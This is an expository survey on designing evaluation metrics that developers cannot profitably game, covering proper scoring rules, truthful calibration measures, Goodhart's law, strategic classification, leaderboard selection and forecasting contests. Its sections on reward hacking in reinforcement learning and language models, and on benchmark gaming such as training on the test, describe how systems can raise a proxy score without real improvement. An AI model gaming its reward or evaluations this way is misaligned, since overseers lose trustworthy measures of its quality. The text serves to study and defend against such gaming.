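# Evaluation metrics for AI systems that developers cannot profitably game

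## What it means to game a metric

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs and the true outcomes into a number. Buyers use these numbers to choose between models and regulators rely on them when approving products, so developers have good reason to want favorable ones. Sometimes there is an easier way to get a favorable number than building a better model. For example, a doctor might know the true risk that each patient's tumor is malignant, and work at a hospital that grades forecasts with a calibration measure, which measures how far the stated risks are from the observed frequencies. The doctor can report each patient's true risk or give every patient the average risk. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) showed that reporting the average earns a better expected score under every calibration measure known until then, although the average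 is of no use to a patient deciding about surgery.

Gaming a metric means improving the measured score without improving what the metric's designer wants it to measure. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to score a single probability so that an honest report does best. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the same question for calibration.

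A predictor takes the facts of a case and returns a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of some event. A classifier returns a category, such as malignant or benign. Applying a threshold to a forecast turns it into a category. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose the more extensive operation once the estimate reaches 10%.

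A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p. If a model puts a group of patients at 10% risk, about 10 in every 100 of them should have or develop the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters with two models of cardiovascular risk that researchers had compared on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Both were about equally good at separating the patients who fell ill from those who did not, but one overestimated the risk. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

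Calibration doesn't prove knowledge, however. A forecaster who gives every patient the average risk is also calibrated, provided the average is right. With unlimited data, the doctor who reports true risks and the doctor who reports the average would therefore both get a perfect result, and the difference in their measured scores comes from chance in a finite sample. Chance affects every score of this kind. For example, someone who rightly gives rain a 70% chance will look wrong on three days in ten. A person choosing a report in advance therefore has to go by the expected score, which is the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

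Models that answer questions or write code are usually tested on a benchmark, a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard publicly ranks the models by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how predictive benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant method of evaluating machine learning models. A researcher with a new algorithm now largely has to justify it by beating the best earlier score. A designer can keep a hidden test set, questions that nobody outside sees before the scoring, so that developers can't learn the answers beforehand. Benchmarks once also came with fixed training data, so that every contestant learned from the same material. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that benchmarks for language models typically supply only the test and leave the training to the developer, which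 gives the developer far more freedom.

### The order of play

Whether the thing under evaluation is a forecast, a chatbot or a drug, the parties move in the same order:

1. The designer commits to a metric or a test protocol and announces it.
2. The developer, who now knows the rule, decides what to submit.
3. Chance settles the outcomes: which tumors prove malignant, which questions the test contains, which patients in a trial recover.
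4. The rule yields a score, and the developer collects whatever the score brings.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and the others respond. Chen and colleagues use it to model leaderboards, where several developers respond at the same time and compete with one another. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses it to model benchmarks whose tasks the evaluator draws at random after the developer has settled on a model. The designer often has to commit early, since a regulator must tell companies what evidence will suffice before they can collect it. Because developers then adapt to the metric, the designer has to judge it by the scores it produces after they have done so, and scores on submissions made without the metric in mind are a poor guide to those.

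In forecasting, the middle steps can be batch or sequential. In the batch setting, the forecaster makes all predictions before seeing any outcome. In the sequential setting, the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction, so the developer can react to good or bad luck.

The developer also knows things that the designer does not. Forecasters know their own beliefs, and a single outcome cannot reveal them, because a rainy day is compatible with a forecast of 30% and with one of 90%. On a leaderboard, the hidden fact is latent quality, the general ability that the benchmark should rank but cannot observe directly. Chen and colleagues assume that developers know this quality for every competing model, while the designer sees only scores. In the model of drug approval in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the company knows how effective its product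 is, while the regulator knows only how effectiveness varies across products. The evaluator can also know things that the developer does not. Truong and colleagues observe that developers often hold private tests for abilities that no public benchmark covers, yet cannot be sure which tasks the evaluator holds. They propose that evaluators deliberately use this uncertainty.

### Four kinds of gaming

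One way to game a metric is to misreport a belief, as the doctor who reports the average does. People who keep score of their own predictions also do this, on a smaller scale. Minding Our Way's *Calibration tools & perverse incentives* describes a diarist who checks how often events marked "80% likely" come true. If only half of them have, the diarist can improve the record by marking as 80% likely a few events that seem at least 90% certain. The graph then looks better, but each new entry is less accurate than the diarist could have made it.

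Developers can also train a model for the test, which is harder to condemn because the model itself changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish training on the test set, where the model learns from the actual test questions, from training on the test task, where the developer prepares it for that type of question, for instance with practice material in the benchmark's format. A hidden test set guards only against training on the test set. Whether training on the test task counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark is for. It is honest improvement if the designer cares about exactly that task. But if the score is supposed to measure general ability, a developer can raise it without improving that ability much. Hardt (2025) warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that over time researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the data, so that test scores misrepresent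 ability.

A developer can game a leaderboard by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers, let a small group of favored companies do this in private. The highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed a typical one, so this practice tends to raise the published score even if the versions are identical or nearly identical copies of one model. Selecting the best result can therefore mislead the public even if every score is genuine.

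One way to game a metric is to enter a weak product and hope for a lucky result. A drug that works no better than existing treatments will occasionally pass a clinical trial by chance. A company that knows its drug is weak may still run the trial if the revenue from approval, multiplied by the chance of a fluke, exceeds the trial's cost. Hossain and colleagues stress that such a company need not falsify anything or act from malice. It buys a chance of approval without improving the drug or, strictly speaking, raising its score.

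These actions call for different remedies. A scoring formula that makes honest forecasting the best strategy does not stop a developer from submitting twenty models and withdrawing nineteen. Keeping the test questions secret does not deter a company with a weak drug, because the company is relying on chance.

A large literature on strategic classification studies gaming by the people a model classifies. They change their own features to get a better decision, for example by opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan or switching schools to improve their class rank. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys this work. As with evaluation metrics, one party announces a rule and others respond to it, but here the model's builder moves first and wants the model to stay accurate after people adapt. With evaluation metrics,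 the builder responds to the metric, and it is the metric that needs protecting.

Both literatures have trouble separating gaming from improvement. Podimata describes one test, which is whether a feature causes the outcome or only correlates with it. Studying harder makes an applicant a better student, while changing schools to get a higher class rank does not. Chen and colleagues add that one competitor can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Developers on a leaderboard therefore have to consider each other's moves as well as the ranking rule.

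### Truthful metrics

The central definition concerns misreporting. Let p be the list of true probabilities for a set of cases, r the list that the forecaster reports, and y the outcomes, each 1 or 0. Let M(r, y) be an error, so that low is good. The metric M is truthful if, for every p and every possible report r,

E[M(p, y)] ≤ E[M(r, y)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes that occur with the probabilities p. In words, no report has a lower expected error than the true one. The metric is strictly truthful if every other report does worse, so that the true report is the only best one. Statisticians use "proper" and "strictly proper" for the same two ideas.

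A popular measure in medicine, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. True probabilities get the best achievable score, but so do any other estimates that rank patients in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2024 guidance that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the measure unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

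Haghtalab and colleagues define a weaker, approximate form of truthfulness. They call a metric (α, β)-truthful if the honest forecaster's expected error is at most α × OPT + β, where OPT is the lowest expected error that any reporting strategy can reach. With α = 1 and β = 0, the metric is exactly truthful. With α = 2 and β = 0, an honest forecaster's expected error can be up to twice OPT. This limits the gain from misreporting without removing it, so a developer in a close race may still misreport. Approximate truthfulness is still useful because, as Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, no measure in the sequential setting can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. They then built measures that come very close to truthful.

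An extreme case shows why the second requirement is indispensable. Suppose M is zero whatever the forecaster reports and whatever happens. M is then perfectly truthful, because every report scores the same and so none beats the truth. It is also worthless, because it gives an expert and a random-number generator the same score. Haghtalab and colleagues use this example to argue that a calibration measure needs two properties besides truthfulness. It should be complete, which means that the error of a calibrated predictor tends to zero as the sample grows, and sound, which means that the error of a miscalibrated predictor does not.

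Requiring strict truthfulness would exclude the all-zero metric but would not guarantee these properties. Squared error, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, is strictly truthful for a single probability. But a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still incurs an error of 0.25 on every toss. Squared error is therefore incomplete as a test of calibration, though it is a good way to score forecasts for other purposes.

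Leaderboards and approval tests have equivalents of the all-zero metric. A leaderboard that ranked models by lottery would give nobody a reason to train for the test. A regulator who rejected every application would never approve a weak drug, but would also keep every good one from patients. Hossain and colleagues therefore have their regulator weigh both approving weak drugs and missing good ones, and they count a good drug as missed whether it fails its trial or its maker never applies.

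Hartline and colleagues interpret truthfulness in two ways. In the game-theoretic reading, p is the forecaster's belief, correct or not, and a truthful metric makes reporting that belief the best strategy. In the machine-learning reading, p is the true probability, and a truthful metric gives the best expected score to the predictor that outputs it, whether or not anyone is acting strategically. Van Calster and colleagues, writing in 2024 for people who evaluate medical models, mean the second reading when they say that a proper measure "cannot be fooled."

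The second reading covers many more cases because it includes developers who have no wish to deceive anyone, such as an engineer who trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a metric that is not truthful can favor a less informative predictor simply because its probabilities are coarser. Developers routinely use calibration errors to compare and tune models, so the engineer's search can arrive at the same distortion that a dishonest forecaster would choose on purpose. The diarist in Minding Our Way similarly reports that misfiled predictions tend to come when playing on autopilot. A truthful metric removes this distortion only in expectation, so a worse predictor can still win by luck on a small sample. Ranking the true probabilities first also doesn't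 determine how the metric should order two predictors that are both wrong.

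## General results on measures that can be manipulated

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers use it as a means of control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people know Goodhart's law in a blunter form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why the measure fails, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

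### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, affects every inexact metric. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the models with the highest scores favors good luck as well as high quality. If luck and quality vary equally across models and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a model that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points above average.

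In the extremal variant, a relationship that held in ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for, so its readings then predict damage poorly. In the causal variant, the person using the metric intervenes in the system and breaks the link between metric and goal. A planner who chooses windmill sites from a model of wind speeds can make the model inaccurate by building so many windmills that they change the wind.

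Regressional, extremal and causal failures can all happen to a designer working alone, but the adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. This variant includes Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt a social indicator once others use it to make decisions, and the cobra effect. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

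A strategic agent usually exploits one of the other mechanisms. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's format exploits the causal effect. One who tests twenty versions of a model and publishes the best result exploits the regressional effect, so reducing the noise in a test helps against both deliberate and innocent selection.

The damage from optimizing a metric depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common, so that the gap has a long tail. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that push a language model's answers toward a higher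 score on a stand-in measure. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the push gets stronger. Quality may rise and then fall, but it doesn't recover afterwards.

### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

A metric can also do harm when nobody fakes anything. Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a developer has 100 hours to divide between accuracy on a benchmark, which the buyer sees, and reliability in unusual cases, which the buyer doesn't. Under a flat fee, the developer loses nothing by dividing the hours as the buyer would like. If the buyer adds a bonus for each benchmark point, every hour spent on reliability costs the developer the bonus it could have earned by working on the benchmark instead. A bigger bonus raises that cost. Accuracy on the benchmark may then really improve while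 the product as a whole gets worse.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer may sensibly pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. That strong response is part of the problem, because workers shift effort from everything else to the rewarded tasks. The argument assumes that the tasks compete for the same effort. If work on accuracy also made an AI model more reliable, a bonus for accuracy would improve both.

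### Putting less weight on a manipulable score

A designer who has to use a score can still choose how much weight to give it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a designer who wants a decision, such as a search ranking or a scholarship, to match a person's true quality. People differ in both their quality and their ability or willingness to game the score, and the designer sees only a score that mixes the two. People game the score more when the decision depends more on it.

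A small version of the model fits an agency that turns developers' test scores into ratings. Let q be a developer's quality, g its gaming ability and w the weight that the agency puts on the score. Then

score = q + w × g, and rating = w × score.

Suppose that q and g are unrelated, and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The rating misses the true quality by w²g − (1 − w)q, so the expected squared error is

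(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the price of ignoring part of the real differences in quality. The second comes from gaming that leaks into the rating. Four ways of choosing the weight give these results:

| How the agency chooses the weight | Weight w | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the best prediction from data collected before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
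| Keep refitting to new data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commit in advance to the weight with the lowest error | 0.59 | 0.289 |

The naive agency, which expects nobody to react, does no better than one that ignores the scores. When it sees that developers have begun to game, it can run a new regression to estimate how well scores now predict quality. In this example, the regression gives a new weight of 1/(1 + w²), where w is the current weight. Starting from 1, the agency would move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68, where the new weight equals the current one.

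At that point the agency makes the best possible use of its data, but it can still do better by lowering the weight slightly, which reduces gaming and makes the data cleaner. Because the agency starts from the best use of its data, a small reduction adds almost no error from underusing the scores. Lowering the weight to 0.59 cuts the error due to muddled scores from 0.318 to 0.258 and adds only 0.031 for underusing them. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below every positive weight at which refitting can settle.

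For example, suppose one developer has quality 1 and no gaming ability, and another has quality 0 and gaming ability 1. Both get a rating of 1 when the weight is 1, but when the weight is 0.59, the first gets 0.59 and the second gets 0.35.

The gain depends on the agency committing to its chosen weight. Once the scores are in, a regression on them would give a weight of 0.74, and if the agency switches to that weight, developers will expect it to do so next time. Competition makes this commitment harder. A single college that gave test results less weight than the data justify would be at a disadvantage to other colleges, so the advice suits a designer with market power, such as a dominant search engine, better than one buyer among many.

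The model also treats gaming as pure waste and allows only linear rules. Gaming does harm in the model because developers differ in their ability to game. If every developer gamed by the same amount, the agency could subtract that amount. If gaming ability is valuable in itself, as when skill at preparing for a test predicts later success, the advice can reverse. In the example above, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer is trying to measure. When the designer has several measures, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on the easiest to manipulate. A credit score might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much credit the borrower is using now.

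### When a rule can induce improvement

Students who face an exam may cheat, but they may also study, and a teacher who ignored the exam would lose that benefit. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can get people to choose useful effort. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The activities raise features such as test and homework scores, and the evaluator sees only those features.

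Their main example is a classroom. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Dishonesty raises either score faster than studying does, but replacing an hour of studying without losing any points would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. Studying is the faster way to raise both scores together, so some grading scheme makes it the student's best choice. If points rise in proportion to time, any scheme that gives the test between a third and two thirds of the grade will work. A grade based on the test alone would lead the student to cheat.

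If cheating and copying each yielded 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each could replace an hour of studying. The student would then have 12 minutes left over to earn more points, so no choice of weights could make studying worthwhile. In general, a rule that never lowers the result when a feature rises can induce an activity only if no mix of activities produces equally high features with less total effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this condition holds, a weighted sum of the features can induce the activity, so more complicated rules of this kind are unnecessary.

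The condition favors combinations of measures that honest work raises together but tricks raise only one at a time. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its door, but better food brings both reviews and visitors. The evaluator needs to know how effort turns into features, which is hard when developers keep inventing new tricks. Hiding the rule is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because decisions leak information about the rule and secrecy favors insiders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to features that affect one another and to people who only partly know the rule. Even when people have full information, finding a suitable rule can be computationally hard.

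*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies a whole population rather than one person's effort. People start with different features and can change them with effort. The designer of the evaluation wants the highest average true quality after everyone has responded, but sees only some of the features. An insurer, for example, may know how sharply a driver brakes but not the driver's other habits.

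If true quality and the evaluation are both weighted sums of features, the best rule gives the visible features the same weights they have in true quality and drops the hidden ones. The designer can find this rule without any information about the population. A pass mark is harder to design because it moves only the people who are close enough to reach it. Suppose quality depends equally on three features, of which the designer sees the second and third. Everyone starts at 0 on the first two, scores on the third are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and each person is willing to move at most 1 unit to pass. With a pass mark of 1 on the second feature, everyone improves by a full unit. A pass mark on the sum of the two visible features, which copies their true weights, moves only the people near the line and achieves at most a twentieth of that improvement.

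The designer of a pass mark therefore has to know where people start. Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees roughly a quarter of the best possible gain if the data contain some measurement noise and the designer has a tool for finding dense groups of people. They also assume that the designer knows how features determine true quality, which a benchmark's designer often doesn't.

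Adding an easier target can reduce total improvement. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies people who aim for the nearest target above their current level. For example, one student starts at level 0 and another at level 4, and each can climb up to 6 levels. With a single target at level 6, they improve by 6 and 2 levels, or 8 in total. If a target is added at level 3, the first student stops there and the total falls to 5.

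### Proxies that can never mislead

A stronger guarantee would be that raising a metric never lowers true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward the system receives. In the paper's terms, the pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

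"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. It sometimes gives a better result the same score, but it never scores a worse result higher. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

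The robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Most systems have far more policies, including ones that choose actions at random with any probabilities. If the available policies include even a small region in which behavior can vary in every direction, the proxy and the true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

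The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so every reward function has a direction of change in those frequencies that raises it fastest. If this direction differs at all between the proxy and the true reward, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that score near the top on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still leaves room for such a change.

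The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, as the robot example suggests. A designer can gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The altered reward then no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it doesn't contradict the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem needs an added condition, that the policies don't all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. The paper also extends the negative result to simulators. An imperfect simulator of the real environment will generally rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and limiting the test to a finite list of policies may not prevent this.

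These theorems establish only whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether anyone would find it, how much harm it would do or how much effort it would take to reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The classroom example shows why effort matters. With equal weights on test and homework, a student who cheats for two hours gets a better grade than one who studies for one hour, though the second has learned more, so the grade is hackable. Yet a student with a fixed amount of time gets the highest grade by studying. Similarly, a truthful metric only has to give the true report the highest score.

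Weaker definitions leave room for guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) then bounds the risk. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, with both on a standard scale. Let a be the new policy's gain on the proxy, and let D measure how far its behavior has moved from the base policy's (the chi-squared divergence). The true improvement is at least

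r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(D − a²).

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a policy that has moved a short way from familiar behavior (D = 1.25) has improved true performance by at least 0.5. If it has moved much further for the same proxy gain (D = 5), the lower bound falls to −0.4 and no longer rules out harm. Limiting how far a developer may depart from familiar behavior can therefore make an imperfect metric safe to use.

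### What a designer can change

These results give a designer four options. One is to change what the metric rewards by choosing a truthful score, lowering the weight on a manipulable measure, or adding a second measure that honest work raises along with the first. But under the multitask argument, stronger rewards for measured work will draw effort away from whatever remains unmeasured.

Designers can also make gaming harder relative to improvement. In the classroom where cheating and copying each earn 5 points an hour, no grading scheme can make studying the better choice. If closer supervision cuts cheating on the test to 3 points an hour, a grading scheme can do so, even if copying remains as easy as before. Some designers instead give every model the same practice before a test, which makes private practice less valuable, while others use contracts that make a company stake money on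 its own claims. It is hard to calculate how much to discourage gaming. Podimata notes that most models of strategic behavior assume the designer already knows how hard manipulation is.

The designer can also reduce the chance error in scores, which developers could exploit by publishing the best of many nearly identical models. Testing on four times as many randomly drawn questions halves both the error and the advantage developers gain from it. Adding questions does not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong ability.

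Finally, the designer can make developers commit before they know the outcome. A developer who must name one model before seeing any scores can still get a lucky score, but can't try twenty models and pick the one with the luckiest score. Early commitment doesn't stop developers from training for the test, or a company from running a single trial of a weak drug and hoping for a lucky result.

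## Scoring a single probability, and what changes when only the winner is paid

A forecaster who has to commit in advance can still report a probability they don't believe. For a single event, the standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

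Brier proposed scoring a forecast by its squared error, (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score. The main alternative is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

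### Why honesty gives the lowest expected error

Suppose the event has probability p. The expected squared error of the report r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= p − 2pr + r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so squared error is strictly truthful. A report that is 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected error, whatever the true probability.

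Absolute error, the distance between r and y, rewards exaggeration, though it looks as reasonable as squared error. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)r, which is linear in r, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. Someone who believes that rain has a 60% chance expects an absolute error of 0.48 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. Under squared error, the same exaggeration raises the expected error from 0.24 to 0.40.

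Log loss is also strictly truthful, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the forecaster had said 0.1%, the squared error would hardly differ, but the log loss would be 6.9, and at 0% it would be infinite. Developers also train models with log loss, since minimizing it on a data set is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most popular way of estimating probabilities from data.

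### The curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and one theorem describes them all. John McCarthy found a version of it in 1956. Leonard Savage gave the best-known form in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended it to very general kinds of outcomes in 2007.

The theorem is easiest to picture with a score where higher is better, such as 1 minus the squared error. If we plot the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probability against that probability, the curve is a shallow bowl, with a height of 1 at probabilities 0 and 1 and a height of 0.75 at probability 0.5.

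A straight line that touches the underside of the bowl at 0.6 gives the scores for a report of 60%. Its height is 0.84 at the right edge of the graph, which is the score if the event happens, and 0.64 at the left edge, which is the score if it doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper scores.

The same line gives the expected score of a 60% report for any other true probability, because an expected score is a weighted average of the line's heights at the two edges. If the true probability is 90%, a report of 60% scores 0.82 on average, while an honest report scores 0.91, the height of the bowl at that point. The bowl is never below a line that touches it from underneath, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

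Mathematicians call such a curve convex. A score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex curve. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) states this theorem for scores that are always finite and for a wider class. The score is strictly truthful if the curve has no straight stretches. On a straight stretch, a single line touches the curve at many points, so a forecaster whose belief falls there can report any of those probabilities without lowering their expected score. The metric that is always zero is the extreme case, since its whole curve is flat.

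A designer can therefore make the penalty for misreporting largest at chosen probabilities by making the curve bend most there. The curve for squared error bends equally everywhere. Log loss penalizes a tiny misstatement near 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of the same size near 50%.

The choice of proper scoring rule affects how forecasters rank when none of them is exactly right. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 70% and two forecasters say 90% and 51%. Squared error favors the forecaster who said 51%, while another proper rule, the spherical score, favors the one who said 90%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data. They see no way to avoid this and advise designers to choose a rule that suits how the forecasts will be used.

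### Why a proper score is not a calibration error

The derivation above splits expected squared error into the forecaster's distance from the true probability and noise that no forecaster can remove. The distance splits further. Take all the cases that received the same forecast r, and let c be the average true probability among them. Averaged over all cases,

expected squared error = (r − c)² + (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

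The term (r − c)² measures calibration error and is zero if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. The term (c − p)² measures how poorly the forecasts separate cases with different risks. The remainder, p(1 − p), is noise.

Suppose that half of a doctor's patients have a 20% risk of a malignant tumor and the other half have an 80% risk. The doctor could forecast in several ways:

| Forecasts | Calibration part | Separation part | Noise | Expected squared error |
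|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks, 20% and 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Exaggerated risks, 10% and 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Squared error is truthful because it includes both kinds of mistake, so the doctor can't gain by hiding poor calibration behind good separation, or the reverse. The split also explains why squared error fails as a test of calibration. The doctor who says 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but gets the worst result in the table, and the coin forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from noise. Scoring only the calibration part would give the coin forecaster a perfect zero, but it would also give one to the doctor who says 50% for everyone.

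Noise doesn't distort a comparison between two forecasters who answer the same questions, because it adds the same amount to both expected errors. But when forecasters choose their own questions, an honest forecaster can get a much better Brier score by choosing easy ones. An event with a 95% chance contributes noise of 0.0475, against 0.25 for a coin toss.

### When only the best score wins

A proper score makes honesty the best strategy for forecasters who want to maximize their expected score, but outside the laboratory they more often want to beat each other. Witkowski and colleagues mention the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that named its top 2% "superforecasters", and the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for the best predictions of how users would rate movies. This format makes sense for organizers because one big prize attracts more attention than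 many small payments and costs less to administer.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the prize goes to the one with the lower squared error. If both report 60%, they tie, and each wins half the time. If one reports 61% and the other stays at 60%, the first wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The exaggeration raises the first forecaster's expected squared error only from 0.24 to 0.2401, and the prize doesn't depend on expected error.

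The rival can respond with 62%, and neither forecaster has a reason to stop raising their report before 100%. In this contest, reporting 100% is at least as good as any other report, whatever the rival does. The organizer may therefore receive two forecasts of 100% from people who both knew the probability was 60%.

More rivals make the temptation stronger. If ten forecasters all honestly report 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning, and one who moves to 61% again wins 60% of the time. An honest forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%, for which Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is exactly right but can't win, because Bob is closer if the event happens and Charlie is closer if it doesn't.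 She would win half the time if she said 0% or 100% instead.

Real contestants do reason this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize."

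### Why a longer contest may not help

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proved that a long contest does not solve the problem in general, although many people have assumed it does because luck evens out over many events. Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected total score but makes the total more variable. That variability helps a forecaster who would otherwise probably lose but hurts one who is far ahead, who may hedge by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe.

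For example, suppose that one forecaster knows which outcome has an 80% chance in each of 25 independent events, while all the rivals know nothing and report 50% every time. If the informed forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the likelier outcome occurs in more than 65% of the events, which is halfway between 50% and 80%. If they hedge and report 65%, they win if it occurs in more than 57.5%. Hedging raises their chance of winning from about 95% to more than 99%.

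In a model of this kind, Monroe and colleagues proved that the forecasters never settle on reports close to their beliefs, no matter how many events the contest includes. But the reward for hedging shrinks as the number of events grows. With 100 events, the honest forecaster in the example would win more than 99.9% of the time, and might not bother with another strategy.

Two closely matched competitors have less reason to misreport when they are unsure of each other's reports. If each expects to win roughly 20% to 80% of the time, a slightly higher total score raises the chance of winning almost in proportion, so maximizing the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing the expected score. Monroe and colleagues show that both competitors will then report close to their beliefs.

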